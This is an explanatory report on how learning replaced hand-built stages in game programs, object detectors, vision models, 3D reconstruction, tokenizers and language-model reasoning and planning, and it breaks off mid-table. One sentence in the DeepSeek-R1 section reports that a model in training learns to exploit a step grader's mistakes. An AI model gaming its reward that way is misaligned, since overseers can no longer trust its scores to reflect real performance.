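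Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 to train. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful human Stratego player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. In Barrage, a version with eight pieces per side, its network without search beat Niemeijer, the top-ranked player, by 26 wins to 21, with 3 draws. With search, it won a second series 31 to 14, with 5 draws, even though he had had 50 games to study its style, so search probably widened the margin.

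Obscuro, Zhang and Sandholm's program for Fog of War chess, depends much more on search. It keeps a list of every position consistent with its observations and samples at most a few hundred of them for each move. It builds a tree of possible continuations from this sample, then alternates between computing an approximate equilibrium for the tree and extending the promising parts until time runs out. To keep the tree manageable, it discards positions that are relevant only through long chains of reasoning about what each player knows.

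Obscuro beat the top-ranked human at Fog of War chess by 16 games to 4. It had no training for the game and scored positions with Stockfish 14, which assumes that both players see the whole board. When Zhang and Sandholm replaced Stockfish's evaluation with a simple count of material and visible squares, the original version scored 81.9% against the simplified one. Doubling the thinking time helped less as the time grew. Obscuro scored 56.4% with an eighth of a second against a version with a sixteenth, and 52.3% with 16 seconds against a version with 8.

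### The Field-Time Transformer

In *Field-Time Transformers* (November 2026), Fan and Farina, who had both worked on Ataraxos, reported networks that beat search-assisted programs without searching. They started from the observation that most programs compress the whole history of a game into a single list of numbers, whereas people track its parts separately.

The Field-Time Transformer divides a game into "fields". In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, there is one for each of the five colours and one for each of the five ranks. The red field records how many red cards the team has played, which red cards are gone, and which cards in each hand could still be red. An extra global field holds everything else, such as whose turn it is. At time t, the network represents field k as

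x(t,k) = p(k) + Σ E[o(t,k,j)]

where o(t,k,j) is the jth fact recorded in the field, E turns each fact into a list of numbers, and p(k) identifies the field.

The network then alternates between two kinds of attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different inputs. One covers the recent history of a single field, and the other covers all fields at a single step. In Hanabi, with 11 fields and a window of 32 steps, each entry draws on about 43 others instead of 352. The network also scores each action from the field it concerns, so the score for a hint about red cards comes from the red field.

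Hanabi players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. A perfect game scores 25 points. The table gives the percentage of perfect games.

| Players | Ataraxos without search | Ataraxos with search | Field-Time Transformer, no search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.6% | 77.5% | 84.7% |
| 3 | 77.6% | 89.9% | 97.1% |
| 4 | 68.5% | 88.4% | 95.8% |
| 5 | 26.8% | 58.1% | 88.8% |

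With five players, the average score was 24.86, against 24.41 for Ataraxos with search.

The improvement did not come from using a bigger network. In two-player Hanabi, the Field-Time Transformer has 2.56 million parameters. Fan and Farina gave the same training to a 27.7-million-parameter LSTM, an older type of network that compresses the history, with similar computation per decision. The LSTM played 73.2% of its games perfectly. A version of the Field-Time Transformer with attention across fields but not over time reached about 82%, so most of the gain over the LSTM came from organising the input into fields.

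In dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third, the new network beat Ataraxos by 0.236 points per deal when Ataraxos played without search and by 0.194 when it played with search. Search improved Ataraxos's result by only 0.042 points, plus or minus 0.018. In Sokota and colleagues' own tests, search had added 0.107 points against Ataraxos's network.

For Dark Chess, Fan and Farina wrote their own version of Obscuro's search because Zhang and Sandholm had not released the code. The network scored 87.4% against this search with a tree of 1,000 positions, 64.8% with 100,000, 59.6% with a million and 55.7% with three million. Obscuro itself builds a tree of close to a million positions, on average, in five seconds.

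People still choose the fields for each game, which are colours and ranks in Hanabi, card ranks in dou dizhu and the 64 squares in Dark Chess. They also decide what each field records and which actions belong to it. Hand-made structure moved into the input while search was removed, much as Brooks would expect. Ataraxos already had some of this structure, since its Stratego network receives hundreds of hand-designed inputs, such as whether a piece has ever evaded a threat. Training determines how much weight this information gets, as it does with Stockfish's threat inputs.

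### What the comparison does not settle

Fan and Farina didn't test their network with search, so it is unknown how much search would help. In three-player Hanabi, search could raise the share of perfect games by at most 2.9 percentage points, but Dark Chess has no such limit. Search could well help there, particularly if it used evaluations trained for Dark Chess instead of Stockfish's. Zhang and Sandholm suggested learning such evaluations as a next step for Obscuro.

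The Dark Chess result also depends on how closely the copy matches the original, Obscuro. White's average score and the size of the search tree match, but games between copies end in more draws, and the average number of possible positions is about 135,000, compared with 17,000 for Obscuro.

A network that beats a particular program may also still be easy to exploit. In the Dark Chess matches, the network varied its first five moves and then always played the move it rated most likely. A human who studied its games might learn to exploit that. Obscuro's human opponent had a night to analyse the first ten games of their match.

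Search may still have played a part in training. Before playing against itself, the Dark Chess network spent 5,000 rounds imitating a chess network that saw the whole board. That network did not search when it played, but it may have learned from search, as Leela's networks did. Fan and Farina don't explain how it learned.

They also give the number of training steps but not the hardware or the cost. The dou dizhu run took 21 billion steps, about eight times as many as the one in their earlier paper, which took 55 hours on four graphics processors. At the same speed it would have taken about 18 days, though the two networks probably run at different speeds. Strong results in other games have needed less computation. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for seven days on four graphics processors, and it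 beat the two strongest human players of Generals.io, a strategy game.

The reduction in computation during play is clearer. For each decision in Hanabi, Ataraxos simulates the rest of the game 10,000 times, while the Field-Time Transformer runs a small network once.

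## Which stages of older vision and language pipelines did learning replace?

Programs that found objects in pictures or translated text once worked in a series of stages, each using the output of the one before. Learned components replaced most of these stages, often one at a time, so the effect of each change is easier to see than in games.

### Object detection, from SIFT to anchor boxes

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and names it. Until about 2013, detectors started by turning the pixels into hand-designed features. SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform) finds distinctive points, such as the corner of a window, and describes the area around each one with 128 numbers that change little if the camera turns or moves closer. HOG (histogram of oriented gradients) divides the picture into small cells and counts the directions in which brightness changes in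 each. An upright person produces a recognisable pattern of counts, which the detector looked for.

The R-CNN detector, introduced in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013), learned its features instead of using hand-designed ones. It picked out about 2,000 regions that might contain an object, ran a convolutional network on each, and passed the result to a simple classifier for each kind of object. On a standard test, VOC 2010, it reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 54%, compared with 33% for a highly tuned detector that used HOG. A detector scores 100% on this measure if it finds every object and reports nothing else. An earlier system that chose regions the same way but used older features scored 35.1%, so most of the gain probably came from the learned features.

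R-CNN still used a hand-written procedure to choose candidate regions. Selective Search, one of the most popular such procedures, merged neighbouring areas that looked alike. It took two seconds per picture, roughly ten times as long as a fast detection network. *Faster R-CNN* (2015) replaced it with a small network that reuses the detector's features and adds almost no time.

That network introduced a new hand-designed part, the anchor box. Engineers placed boxes of several preset sizes and shapes at each position in the picture, and the network learned to choose among them and adjust them. *DATE* (2022) notes that these sizes and shapes need careful tuning, and credits two detectors, CornerNet and FCOS, with removing anchor boxes. According to *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), detectors without anchors are also easier to move from one dataset to another.

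Other detectors, including the first versions of YOLO, had meanwhile dropped the separate proposal stage and predicted boxes across the whole image in one pass. They were initially faster but somewhat less accurate, as Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025) explain in *RF-DETR*.

### Removing duplicate boxes

All these detectors tended to report the same object several times. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) is a short hand-written procedure that deletes the extra boxes. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every box that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the boxes that remain.

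Suppose a detector reports three faces, each in a box of 100 by 100 pixels. Box A scores 0.9. Box B scores 0.8 and lies 20 pixels to the right of A. Box C scores 0.7 and is on the other side of the picture. Overlap is usually measured as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, which for A and B is 8,000 / 12,000, or 0.67. If the limit is 0.5, non-maximum suppression (NMS) deletes B and keeps A and C.

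NMS cannot distinguish a duplicate box from a box around a second face. If two people's heads are so close that their boxes are 30 pixels apart, the overlap is 7,000 / 13,000, or 0.54, and NMS deletes one of the real faces. Raising the overlap limit would keep that face but also keep more duplicates.

Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, removed both anchors and NMS. Their detector, DETR, makes a fixed number of predictions, many more than a typical picture has objects. During training, an algorithm pairs each real object with exactly one prediction so that the total cost is as low as possible. The cost of a pair is

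cost = −(probability of the correct class) + (error in the box)

If two predictions for a face both have a box error of 0.1 but give it probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, subtracting the probability from the error gives −0.7 and −0.6. Training matches the face to the first prediction, which has the lower value, and pushes the second towards "no object". The predictions can also influence one another through the transformer's attention, so the network can learn to report each face once. Earlier detectors used a similar matching without attention, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) could still improve their results.

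DETR matched a well-optimised Faster R-CNN on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs. It did better on large objects and worse on small ones, and needed much longer training. Later work suggests that how predictions were assigned to objects mattered more than the type of network. *What Makes for End-to-End Object Detection?* (2020) found that older detectors were trained with predictions assigned to objects by location alone. When training also took the predicted class into account, the detectors produced one box per object and no longer needed NMS, without requiring a larger model.

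The leading fast detectors of 2025 and 2026 no longer need hand-designed features, Selective Search, preset anchor boxes or NMS. RF-DETR, a descendant of DETR, was the first real-time detector to exceed 60 on COCO's version of mAP, which also rewards tighter boxes. The YOLO26 detectors, designed to run on many kinds of device, score between 40.9 and 57.5 depending on size. In November 2025, Robinson and colleagues wrote that most YOLO models still relied on NMS and that published speeds for these models often left out the time NMS takes, which makes the hand-written step look faster than it is.

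YOLO26 still trains with the older method alongside the new one. One part of the network learns from many correct boxes per object, which gives it more examples, and a second part learns to predict a single box. Normally only the second part runs after training. Jocher and colleagues keep the first part available for applications where accuracy is critical, so NMS presumably still improves accuracy a little.

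Some of the old ideas also returned in learned form. In one descendant of DETR, each prediction starts from an anchor box whose size and position the network learns. Another descendant has a version that first selects the most promising regions, as a proposal stage did. People still write rules for training. Under an earlier rule, very small objects could fall between the points of the detector's grid and contribute nothing to training. YOLO26's developers therefore wrote a new rule that guarantees each small object some grid points.

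A more radical step is to replace the specialised detector with a general model that writes out the coordinates of each box as text. *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (2025) reports that such models had rarely matched ordinary detectors on COCO. Its own 3-billion-parameter model is competitive with them.

### Convolutions and vision transformers

Brooks's main example of human design inside a network is the convolution, which slides a small filter, often 3 by 3 pixels, across the whole picture. This builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting everywhere.

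These assumptions greatly reduce the number of parameters. A 3-by-3 filter for a black-and-white picture has nine weights, whatever the size of the picture. A layer connecting every pixel of a 224-by-224 picture to every pixel of an equally large output would need about 2.5 billion weights.

In 2020, Dosovitskiy and colleagues mostly dropped both assumptions. Their vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and combines them with attention, so any patch can influence any other from the first layer on. The network could even learn the layout of the patches. *Do Transformers Understand Ancient Roman Coin Motifs Better than CNNs?* (2026) reports that Dosovitskiy's team numbered the patches in a single sequence, and that telling the network their rows and columns brought no significant improvement.

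The same source reports something close to a removal test, comparing the plain transformer with hybrids that put convolutional layers in front of it. The hybrids did better with smaller datasets, but the difference disappeared with larger ones, and the plain transformer was still improving at 300 million training images. Some of the attention in its early layers had become highly local, apparently serving the same function as the missing convolutions.

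Greater training compute does not explain the result. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) reproduces a comparison in which the vision transformers took between 230 and 2,500 processor-core-days to train, while the two convolutional networks took 9,900 and 12,300. With enough data, then, the transformer replaced the convolution. It needed a lot of data to do so, as Brooks would expect. *IBiT* (2025) reports that a vision transformer needs 14 million to 300 million images to overtake convolutional networks.

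Distillation soon reduced the need for data. According to *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), Touvron and colleagues trained a transformer with a teacher, a convolutional network of 84 million parameters that was used only during training.

Convolutions still help in several places. *IBiT* describes convolutional networks as the dominant choice for small, specialised datasets where pretraining on ordinary photographs doesn't help. YOLO detectors still use convolutions because these run on almost any phone or embedded chip.

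Convolutions also remain in the output stage of some large transformers. In *VGGT-Ω*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained networks with up to 10 billion parameters to estimate the distance to every point in a picture. A version of the output stage without convolutions often scored better on benchmarks, but its depth maps had blocky patches, especially in outdoor scenes with sky or mountains. They put back a few convolutional layers that need little compute, which made the surfaces smoother.

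### 3D reconstruction still benefits from geometry

VGGT-Ω belongs to a field in which the classical pipeline has held up much better. The task is to work out, from a set of photographs, where each camera stood and what the scene looks like in three dimensions. The classical method has four main steps:

1. Find distinctive points in each photograph, for example with SIFT.
2. Match points that show the same spot in different photographs.
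3. Use the matches to estimate the position and direction of each camera, and the location of each spot in space.
4. Improve all these estimates together by bundle adjustment.

Bundle adjustment rests on a simple check. If the estimates are right, projecting a point in space back into a photograph should land exactly where the feature was. The program therefore changes the cameras and points to minimise

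Σ ‖x(i,j) − projection of point j into camera i‖²

where x(i,j) is the position at which point j actually appears in photograph i.

"Feed-forward" models skip all four steps and predict the cameras and the scene in one pass through a network. *VGGT* (2025) tested such a model on sets of ten photographs. On RealEstate10K, a dataset of house videos that the model had not trained on, it scored 85.3 out of 100 for camera accuracy in about 0.2 seconds, while a classical pipeline with learned features scored 45.2 in about 15 seconds. Adding bundle adjustment to the network's output raised the score to 93.5 and the total time to 1.8 seconds. On a second dataset, bundle adjustment raised the score from 88.2 to 91.8.

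The network does well when it has ten photographs and the error limit is loose. Meza, Oswald and Sattler (2026), in *Benchmarking Efficient & Effective Camera Pose Estimation Strategies for Novel View Synthesis*, used 25 scenes with camera positions known to the millimetre. The table shows the share of cameras that each method placed within a strict limit and within a looser one. COLMAP is a widely used classical program.

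| Method | Within 1° and 5 cm | Within 5° and 10 cm | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGT | 10.8% | 44.3% | 2.1 s |
| VGGT-Ω | 55.5% | 84.6% | 2.0 s |
| COLMAP | 77.4% | 83.1% | 87.5 s |

In a little over a year, the feed-forward models closed about two thirds of the gap to COLMAP at the strict limit and slightly surpassed it at the looser one. Some uses need accuracy within the strict limit. When Meza and colleagues rendered nine scenes from new viewpoints, the average image quality was 21.7 decibels with VGGT-Ω's camera positions and about 27.6 with COLMAP's. Refining VGGT-Ω's positions with SIFT-style matching and bundle adjustment raised the average to 28.1. This combination beat every COLMAP setting in eight of the nine scenes and took about six minutes per scene, less than half as long as COLMAP at its full setting.

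The combination is less reliable when the network's estimates are poor. With a different network, it beat every COLMAP setting on ten of 21 video scenes. On a palace scene, it reached only 13.9 decibels, against 18.0 for the best COLMAP run. The refinement selects images to compare based on the network's positions, so poor positions probably led it to compare the wrong ones.

Wang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that bundle adjustment can reduce angular errors to a few hundredths of a degree in favourable conditions. It does badly when the camera hardly moves or much of the scene is moving, and the network does better in those cases. On Sintel, a set of animated film scenes, VGGT-Ω scored 40.0 for camera position accuracy, against 22.5 for the best earlier method, which used optimisation.

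The classical pipeline also supplied part of the training data for VGGT-Ω, though the model itself runs without COLMAP. The researchers started with about 40 million videos, found matching points with SIFT and several learned methods, and ran COLMAP on the matches. Strict filtering left 800,000 sequences, about a fifth of the roughly 4 million in the whole training set.

*VGGT-μ* (Dillén, Nordström and colleagues, 2026) replaced only the stage that estimates all the camera positions together, using a much smaller network trained partly by distillation from VGGT-Ω. It kept the SIFT matches and the final bundle adjustment. On photographs of five tourist landmarks, this pipeline took 81 seconds after matching, compared with 358 for GLOMAP, a fast classical program, and was slightly more accurate. A fast network trained on many scenes suits the global estimate, while the hand-written part checks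 the details against the photographs.

### Taggers, parsers and phrase tables

Language programs once had a similar chain of stages. A tagger labelled each word with its part of speech, such as "saw" as a verb or a noun. A parser then worked out the grammatical structure, such as which noun an adjective described. If the tagger chose the wrong label, the parser usually built the wrong structure.

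Many translation programs of the 2000s relied on a phrase table, with or without a tagger and parser. The table listed phrases in one language with possible translations and their probabilities, which the program estimated by counting phrases in texts that people had translated. The German "das alte Haus" might have entries for "the old house" at 0.6 and "the old building" at 0.1 (invented numbers). A search procedure then tried different combinations and orders of phrases and scored each result with a weighted sum of the logarithms of several probabilities, including one for how natural it sounded in the target language.

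From about 2014, researchers trained single networks to read a sentence and write its translation, without any of these stages. In 2020, Carion and colleagues noted that end-to-end training had already brought significant advances in machine translation and speech recognition, and they wanted the same for object detection. Their detector, DETR, used the transformer, which was originally a network for translation.

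Engineers already built phrase tables and most taggers from data, but they designed the division into stages by hand, including what each stage passed to the next. End-to-end training removed that division, and a modern language model translates without a separate tagger, parser or phrase table.

### Tokenization has persisted

Almost every language model is still preceded by a hand-designed stage, the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number. The usual method, byte-pair encoding (BPE), starts from single bytes (one byte is one letter in plain English text) and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair.

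In the text "low low lower lowest", the pair "l" and "o" occurs four times, so BPE joins it into "lo". It then joins "lo" and "w" into "low", which also occurs four times, and "low" and "e" into "lowe", which occurs twice. If it stops there, "lower" is split into "lowe" and "r". Because BPE chooses pieces by frequency, they may not match the meaningful parts of a word. The language model receives only an ID number for each piece, so it has to learn the spelling indirectly.

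As *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) explains, engineers choose the tokenizer before training the language model, and the model cannot revise it. The main reason to keep the tokenizer is that it saves computation. A typical token covers about four bytes, so a model that reads bytes must process about four times as many positions for the same text.

Alternatively, a model can choose the pieces. The Byte Latent Transformer uses a small language model to estimate how hard each next byte is to predict, and starts a new piece where the uncertainty is high. *Entropy-Driven Pre-Tokenization for Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) reports that the Byte Latent Transformer performs about as well as models that use BPE at 8 billion parameters. A learned module replaces the tokenizer, but the model still groups bytes before most of its computation.

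In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) removed the tokenizer, which groups bytes into tokens, and trained ordinary transformers directly on bytes. The byte models predicted text better than models with a tokenizer when both had the same number of parameters. But the models with a tokenizer always did better when both used the same total training computation, so scale has not absorbed the tokenizer.

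In a further experiment, Wang, Luo and colleagues ran the layers of the models with a tokenizer four times, adding computation but no parameters. This closed most of the gap to the byte models, so much of the byte models' advantage at equal size seems to come from the extra computation that longer sequences require.

The original comparison also favoured the byte models, because only they received two hand-designed aids. One adds information about short strings of neighbouring bytes to each input. The other averages groups of four bytes during the first 30% of training. Both kinds of model improved with these aids, but the byte models improved more. The byte models still performed worse at equal computation, which makes the tokenizer's advantage more convincing. The aids also group bytes in a simple way, so they did some of the tokenizer's job in the input and early in training.

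Models that read bytes have a clear advantage over models with a tokenizer when spelling matters. On CUTE, a test of manipulating the letters and words of a text, the byte model with 3 billion parameters scored 99.9%, while the tokenizer model scored 80.8%. With 200 million parameters, the tokenizer model scored 69.9%, so scale helps, but slowly. The byte models were also better at reading text in pictures.

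The byte models also formed their own groups. When a model with 1 billion parameters copied a string of words without spaces, its middle layers repeatedly drew information from a few positions near the ends of the words. When the researchers forced 7 of its 28 layers to work on groups averaging about four bytes, without retraining, its results on several tasks stayed close to the original. The same change made the results of a model with a tokenizer much worse.

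Byte models could run more efficiently because most bytes in the middle of a word are easy to predict. A small model can draft several bytes for the large model to check together. In one test, the large byte model accepted 3.4 times as many drafted tokens as its counterpart with a tokenizer. But each of its tokens was a single byte, so the accepted drafts probably contained slightly less text.

BPE also persists out of habit and convenience. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) attributes its dominance partly to fast, well-tested software and to the influence of early open models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA. A rival method, unigram tokenization, splits words into pieces that better match their meaningful parts, but developers seldom use it because it is harder to implement and takes more computation to run.

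## Do language models still need external planners, tree search and step-by-step graders?

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers tried to improve language models' reasoning by prompting the models to write out their steps, searching over alternative steps, and grading each step. In mathematics, training has since replaced much of this. External tools are harder to replace in planning, because classical planners, which contain no language model, already solve formally described problems and guarantee their solutions.

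### Prompts, trees and step graders

Chain-of-thought prompting, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2022, gets a model to write intermediate steps before its answer, usually by showing it worked examples. Kojima and colleagues found that the instruction "Let's think step by step" could work without examples. To multiply 17 by 24, the model might write 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 before adding the results to get 408. Each step becomes part of the input for the next one, so the model can use more computation on a harder problem.

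How much this helps depends on the model. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) tested it on 40 solvable planning tasks, using older models without special training in reasoning. It raised GPT-4o's success rate from 57.5% to 77.5% but did not improve Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's. With so few tasks, even GPT-4o's gain was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

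A single chain has no procedure for returning to an earlier step and trying another. Tree of Thoughts, which Yao and colleagues proposed in 2023, adds one:

1. The model proposes several next steps from the current partial solution.
2. It rates each result, for instance as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible".
3. A search program drops the poor branches and expands the promising ones.
4. The process repeats until a branch reaches a complete solution.

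*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with the puzzle of making 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13. Starting with 13 − 9 = 4 leaves 4, 4 and 10. Then 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, which multiply to 24. Starting with 9 × 13 = 117 cannot reach 24, and a good rating would let the search drop that branch early. According to *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026), Yao and colleagues' method did substantially better than a single chain, especially on harder problems.

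However, the search depends on accurate ratings. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) found that a model's own criticisms were often wrong on this puzzle, even though simple arithmetic can check an answer. In the planning tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, Tree of Thoughts used about 22 times as many tokens as asking directly for a plan and lowered the success rate of three of the four models, including GPT-4o, which fell from 57.5% to 42.5%.

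Tree search can also run out of tokens before it finishes a solution. Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, ran a version of Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods that AlphaZero uses, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The search produced no answer to 74% of the problems in a mathematics test with about 3,000 tokens per problem, and to 31% with 10,000. Another method saved tokens by merging similar branches, but it permanently discarded alternatives and soon had nothing left to explore, so allowing more tokens hardly helped.

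A process reward model is a network that grades each step of a solution. Suppose it scores the steps of a proof 0.95, 0.90, 0.20 and 0.25. The drop suggests an error in the third step, which a grader that checks only the final answer could not locate. Engineers can use the scores to choose among finished solutions, guide a tree search or reward individual steps during training. Lightman and colleagues trained such a model on steps that people had labelled, and it was better at choosing among finished solutions than graders trained only on final answers.

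Labelling steps by hand is expensive. A cheaper method is to have a model continue from each step several times and count how often it reaches the right answer. If six of eight continuations succeed, the step scores 0.75. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that graders trained on these estimates perform worse than graders trained on labels from people or from a language model acting as judge. This is probably because a continuation can recover from a wrong step or fail after a right one.

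### How DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason from final answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model without grading its individual steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company started with a general language model and gave it mathematics, coding and logic problems, but no human examples of how to reason. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem. A program rewarded solutions with a correct final answer or code that passed the tests, and separately rewarded use of the prescribed format.

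Training then made the better solutions in each group more likely. The strength of the adjustment for solution i is

A(i) = (r(i) − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

where r(i) is its reward. Suppose that 4 of the 16 solutions are correct and that correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct solution gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every step of a solution gets the same adjustment, including any bad step in a solution that ends correctly.

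With training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions became much longer, and it began to check its work, go back and try alternatives. Tree of Thoughts needed a separate program to do this. Sampling many answers from a model without such training helped much less. GPT-4o scored 9.3% with one answer and 13.4% with a vote over 64 answers.

The answer checker counts as kept for training only, because the finished model can answer without it. DeepSeek's researchers still used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, where no program can check the answer.

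The researchers tried process reward models, which grade each reasoning step, but abandoned them for three reasons. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is right, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, a model in training learns to exploit the grader's mistakes, and retraining the grader takes more resources and complicates the process. They found step graders good at ranking finished answers, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale training.

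*DeepSeek-R1* also reports an attempt to use AlphaZero's recipe of repeatedly training on the results of tree search. A chess position usually has a few dozen legal moves, while a language model chooses each token from many thousands. The number of branches therefore had to be limited, which sometimes trapped the search among poor solutions. The value model guiding the search was also hard to train well enough for repeated improvement. The paper adds that these failures do not show that the methods cannot work, and that tree search with an already trained value model can still help when the system is in use.

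Training on final answers also seems to teach models to judge steps. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is PRM Necessary?*, tested this on ProcessBench, a set of correct and faulty mathematical solutions. Its score combines accuracy on the two kinds of solution:

F1 = 2 × (accuracy on faulty solutions) × (accuracy on correct solutions) / (sum of the two accuracies)

The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B scored 83.5 and 83.7. The best specially trained step grader scored 78.3, although it had more than twice as many parameters as QwQ-32B. Reasoning models may still cost more to run because they can write at length before giving a judgement.

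When Feng and colleagues used specialised step graders to choose among a reasoning model's answers, the graders often did worse than picking the most common answer. Having the model grade its own answers worked better, but on difficult problems fewer than 10% of the solutions it accepted were correct.

### Tree search after DeepSeek-R1

In *DeepSearch*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) successfully used tree search during training. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that had already undergone 24,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning. For problems the model usually failed, they built a tree of possible reasoning steps and checked the final answers. They then passed a score of +1 or −1 back along the path, weighted towards the later steps, which let them score individual steps without a trained step grader. If every answer was wrong, they trained the model to avoid the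 one it had been most confident about.

The table gives the average score on six mathematics tests.

| Further training | GPU hours | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.70% |
| Without tree search | 326 | 61.78% |
| Without tree search, longer | 1,883 | 62.02% |
| With tree search | 330 | 62.95% |

Tree search added 1.17 points with almost the same amount of compute. The gain took considerable engineering, since the simplest version scored 60.27%, below the starting model. Wu and colleagues describe their method as 72 times more efficient than the original model's training, but this leaves out the 24,000 hours of earlier training that their own result depends on. Still, tree search can succeed where DeepSeek's attempt failed, at least with a small model. Wu and colleagues used it only during training, and the reported scores come from the model answering on its own.

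Distillation is another way to keep search out of the finished system. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) describes earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, who trained a model to prefer the branches that Tree of Thoughts had kept over those it had dropped. The trained model matched the search's quality using the same amount of compute as an ordinary chain of thought. Leela's chess networks learn from search in a similar way.

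Researchers still build systems that search while answering. *Empirical-MCTS* (2026) adds a memory to tree search, so that reasoning patterns that worked on one problem can help with later ones. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) reports that the benefit of search often depends on how accurately a reward model or other judge evaluates the candidates. Coding agents have an advantage here because they can run each candidate program.

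The removal test would compare a strong reasoning model with and without tree search, using the same number of tokens. The experiments by Mahila and colleagues and Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues don't settle whether search helps such a model, because both used models without reasoning training. The case for search at inference time is therefore much weaker for language models than for chess programs, where adding search to the same network gains hundreds of Elo points.

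### How classical planners work

A planning problem consists of a starting situation, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it is taken, and effects, which are true afterwards. Planners usually read these problems in a formal language called PDDL.

*PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests for language models, includes a world of blocks on a table. A hand can hold one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose block C is on A, and B stands alone. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six actions:

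1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put C down.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

A plan that starts by picking up A is invalid because C is on top of it. Putting A on B right after moving C achieves half the goal, but the hand then has to take A off B again to move B. Such conflicts between parts of a goal make planning difficult.

Classical planners search through possible situations, often using a quick estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. One estimate, called h_add, ignores the fact that actions can make things false. Facts that are already true cost 0. Any other fact costs

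1 + the sum of the costs of the preconditions of the cheapest action that makes it true

and the estimate is the sum over all parts of the goal. In the example, getting B onto C costs 2, for picking up B and stacking it. Getting A onto B costs 3, because C has to come off first. The total is 5 instead of 6, because the estimate treats the hand as still empty after it lifts C and so leaves out putting C down.

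This old, hand-designed estimate, h_add, still performs well. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) compared several ways of ranking problems by the length of their shortest plan. Across three kinds of problem, the average rank correlation was 0.93 for h_add, 0.83 for a language model shown solved examples, and 0.40 for a network they designed for the task.

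### The argument that language models cannot plan

Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models cannot plan on their own. They said the models know a lot about actions and typical plans, but that this knowledge isn't enough to put the actions in an order that works. A model's wedding plan, for example, can look sensible because nobody checks whether each step can be carried out.

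Their main evidence came from PlanBench. Claude 3 Opus, the best model in their comparison, solved 356 of 600 block-stacking problems without a worked example. They then disguised the same problems by renaming the actions and conditions. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), the disguised actions are "attack", "feast", "succumb" and "overcome", and an attack requires "province", "planet" and "harmony". Claude 3 Opus solved none of the disguised problems. The names make no difference to a classical planner, so the researchers concluded that the models were probably recalling plans rather than constructing them.

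They also argued that a model cannot fix this by checking its own answers. When GPT-4 was asked to colour a network so that no two connected points shared a colour, it was no better at checking solutions than at finding them. Its results got worse when it criticised its own answers, because it rejected correct colourings.

Their proposed remedy, LLM-Modulo, pairs the model with external checkers. The model suggests a plan, and a program such as VAL, which validates plans against the PDDL description, reports any errors. The model revises the plan until it passes or the attempts run out. With up to 15 rounds of feedback, the system solved 82% of the blocks problems and 70% of a set of delivery problems, but only about 10% of the disguised blocks problems. Even with a checker to reject bad plans, the model still has to come up with a good one.

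Kambhampati and colleagues had argued that a system that takes constant time per token cannot be doing principled reasoning, but reasoning models soon got around this limit by writing more tokens for harder problems. Later in 2024, much of the same group tested OpenAI's o1-preview in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024). The model solved 97.8% of the ordinary blocks problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, or 37.3% when the new names were random strings. It solved only 23.6% of a harder set of problems that needed at least 20 actions. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all the ordinary and disguised problems in about 0.12 seconds each, while o1-preview took 40 seconds or more.

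### Frontier models against classical planners

By 2026, the best language models were solving about as many planning problems as strong planners. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 360 new problems of eight kinds for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), which they later updated with newer models. Some problems had hundreds of blocks and needed plans of over 1,000 actions. Each language model had one attempt and no tools, and the plan validator VAL checked every plan. They also made disguised versions of the problems by replacing all names with random strings.

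| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
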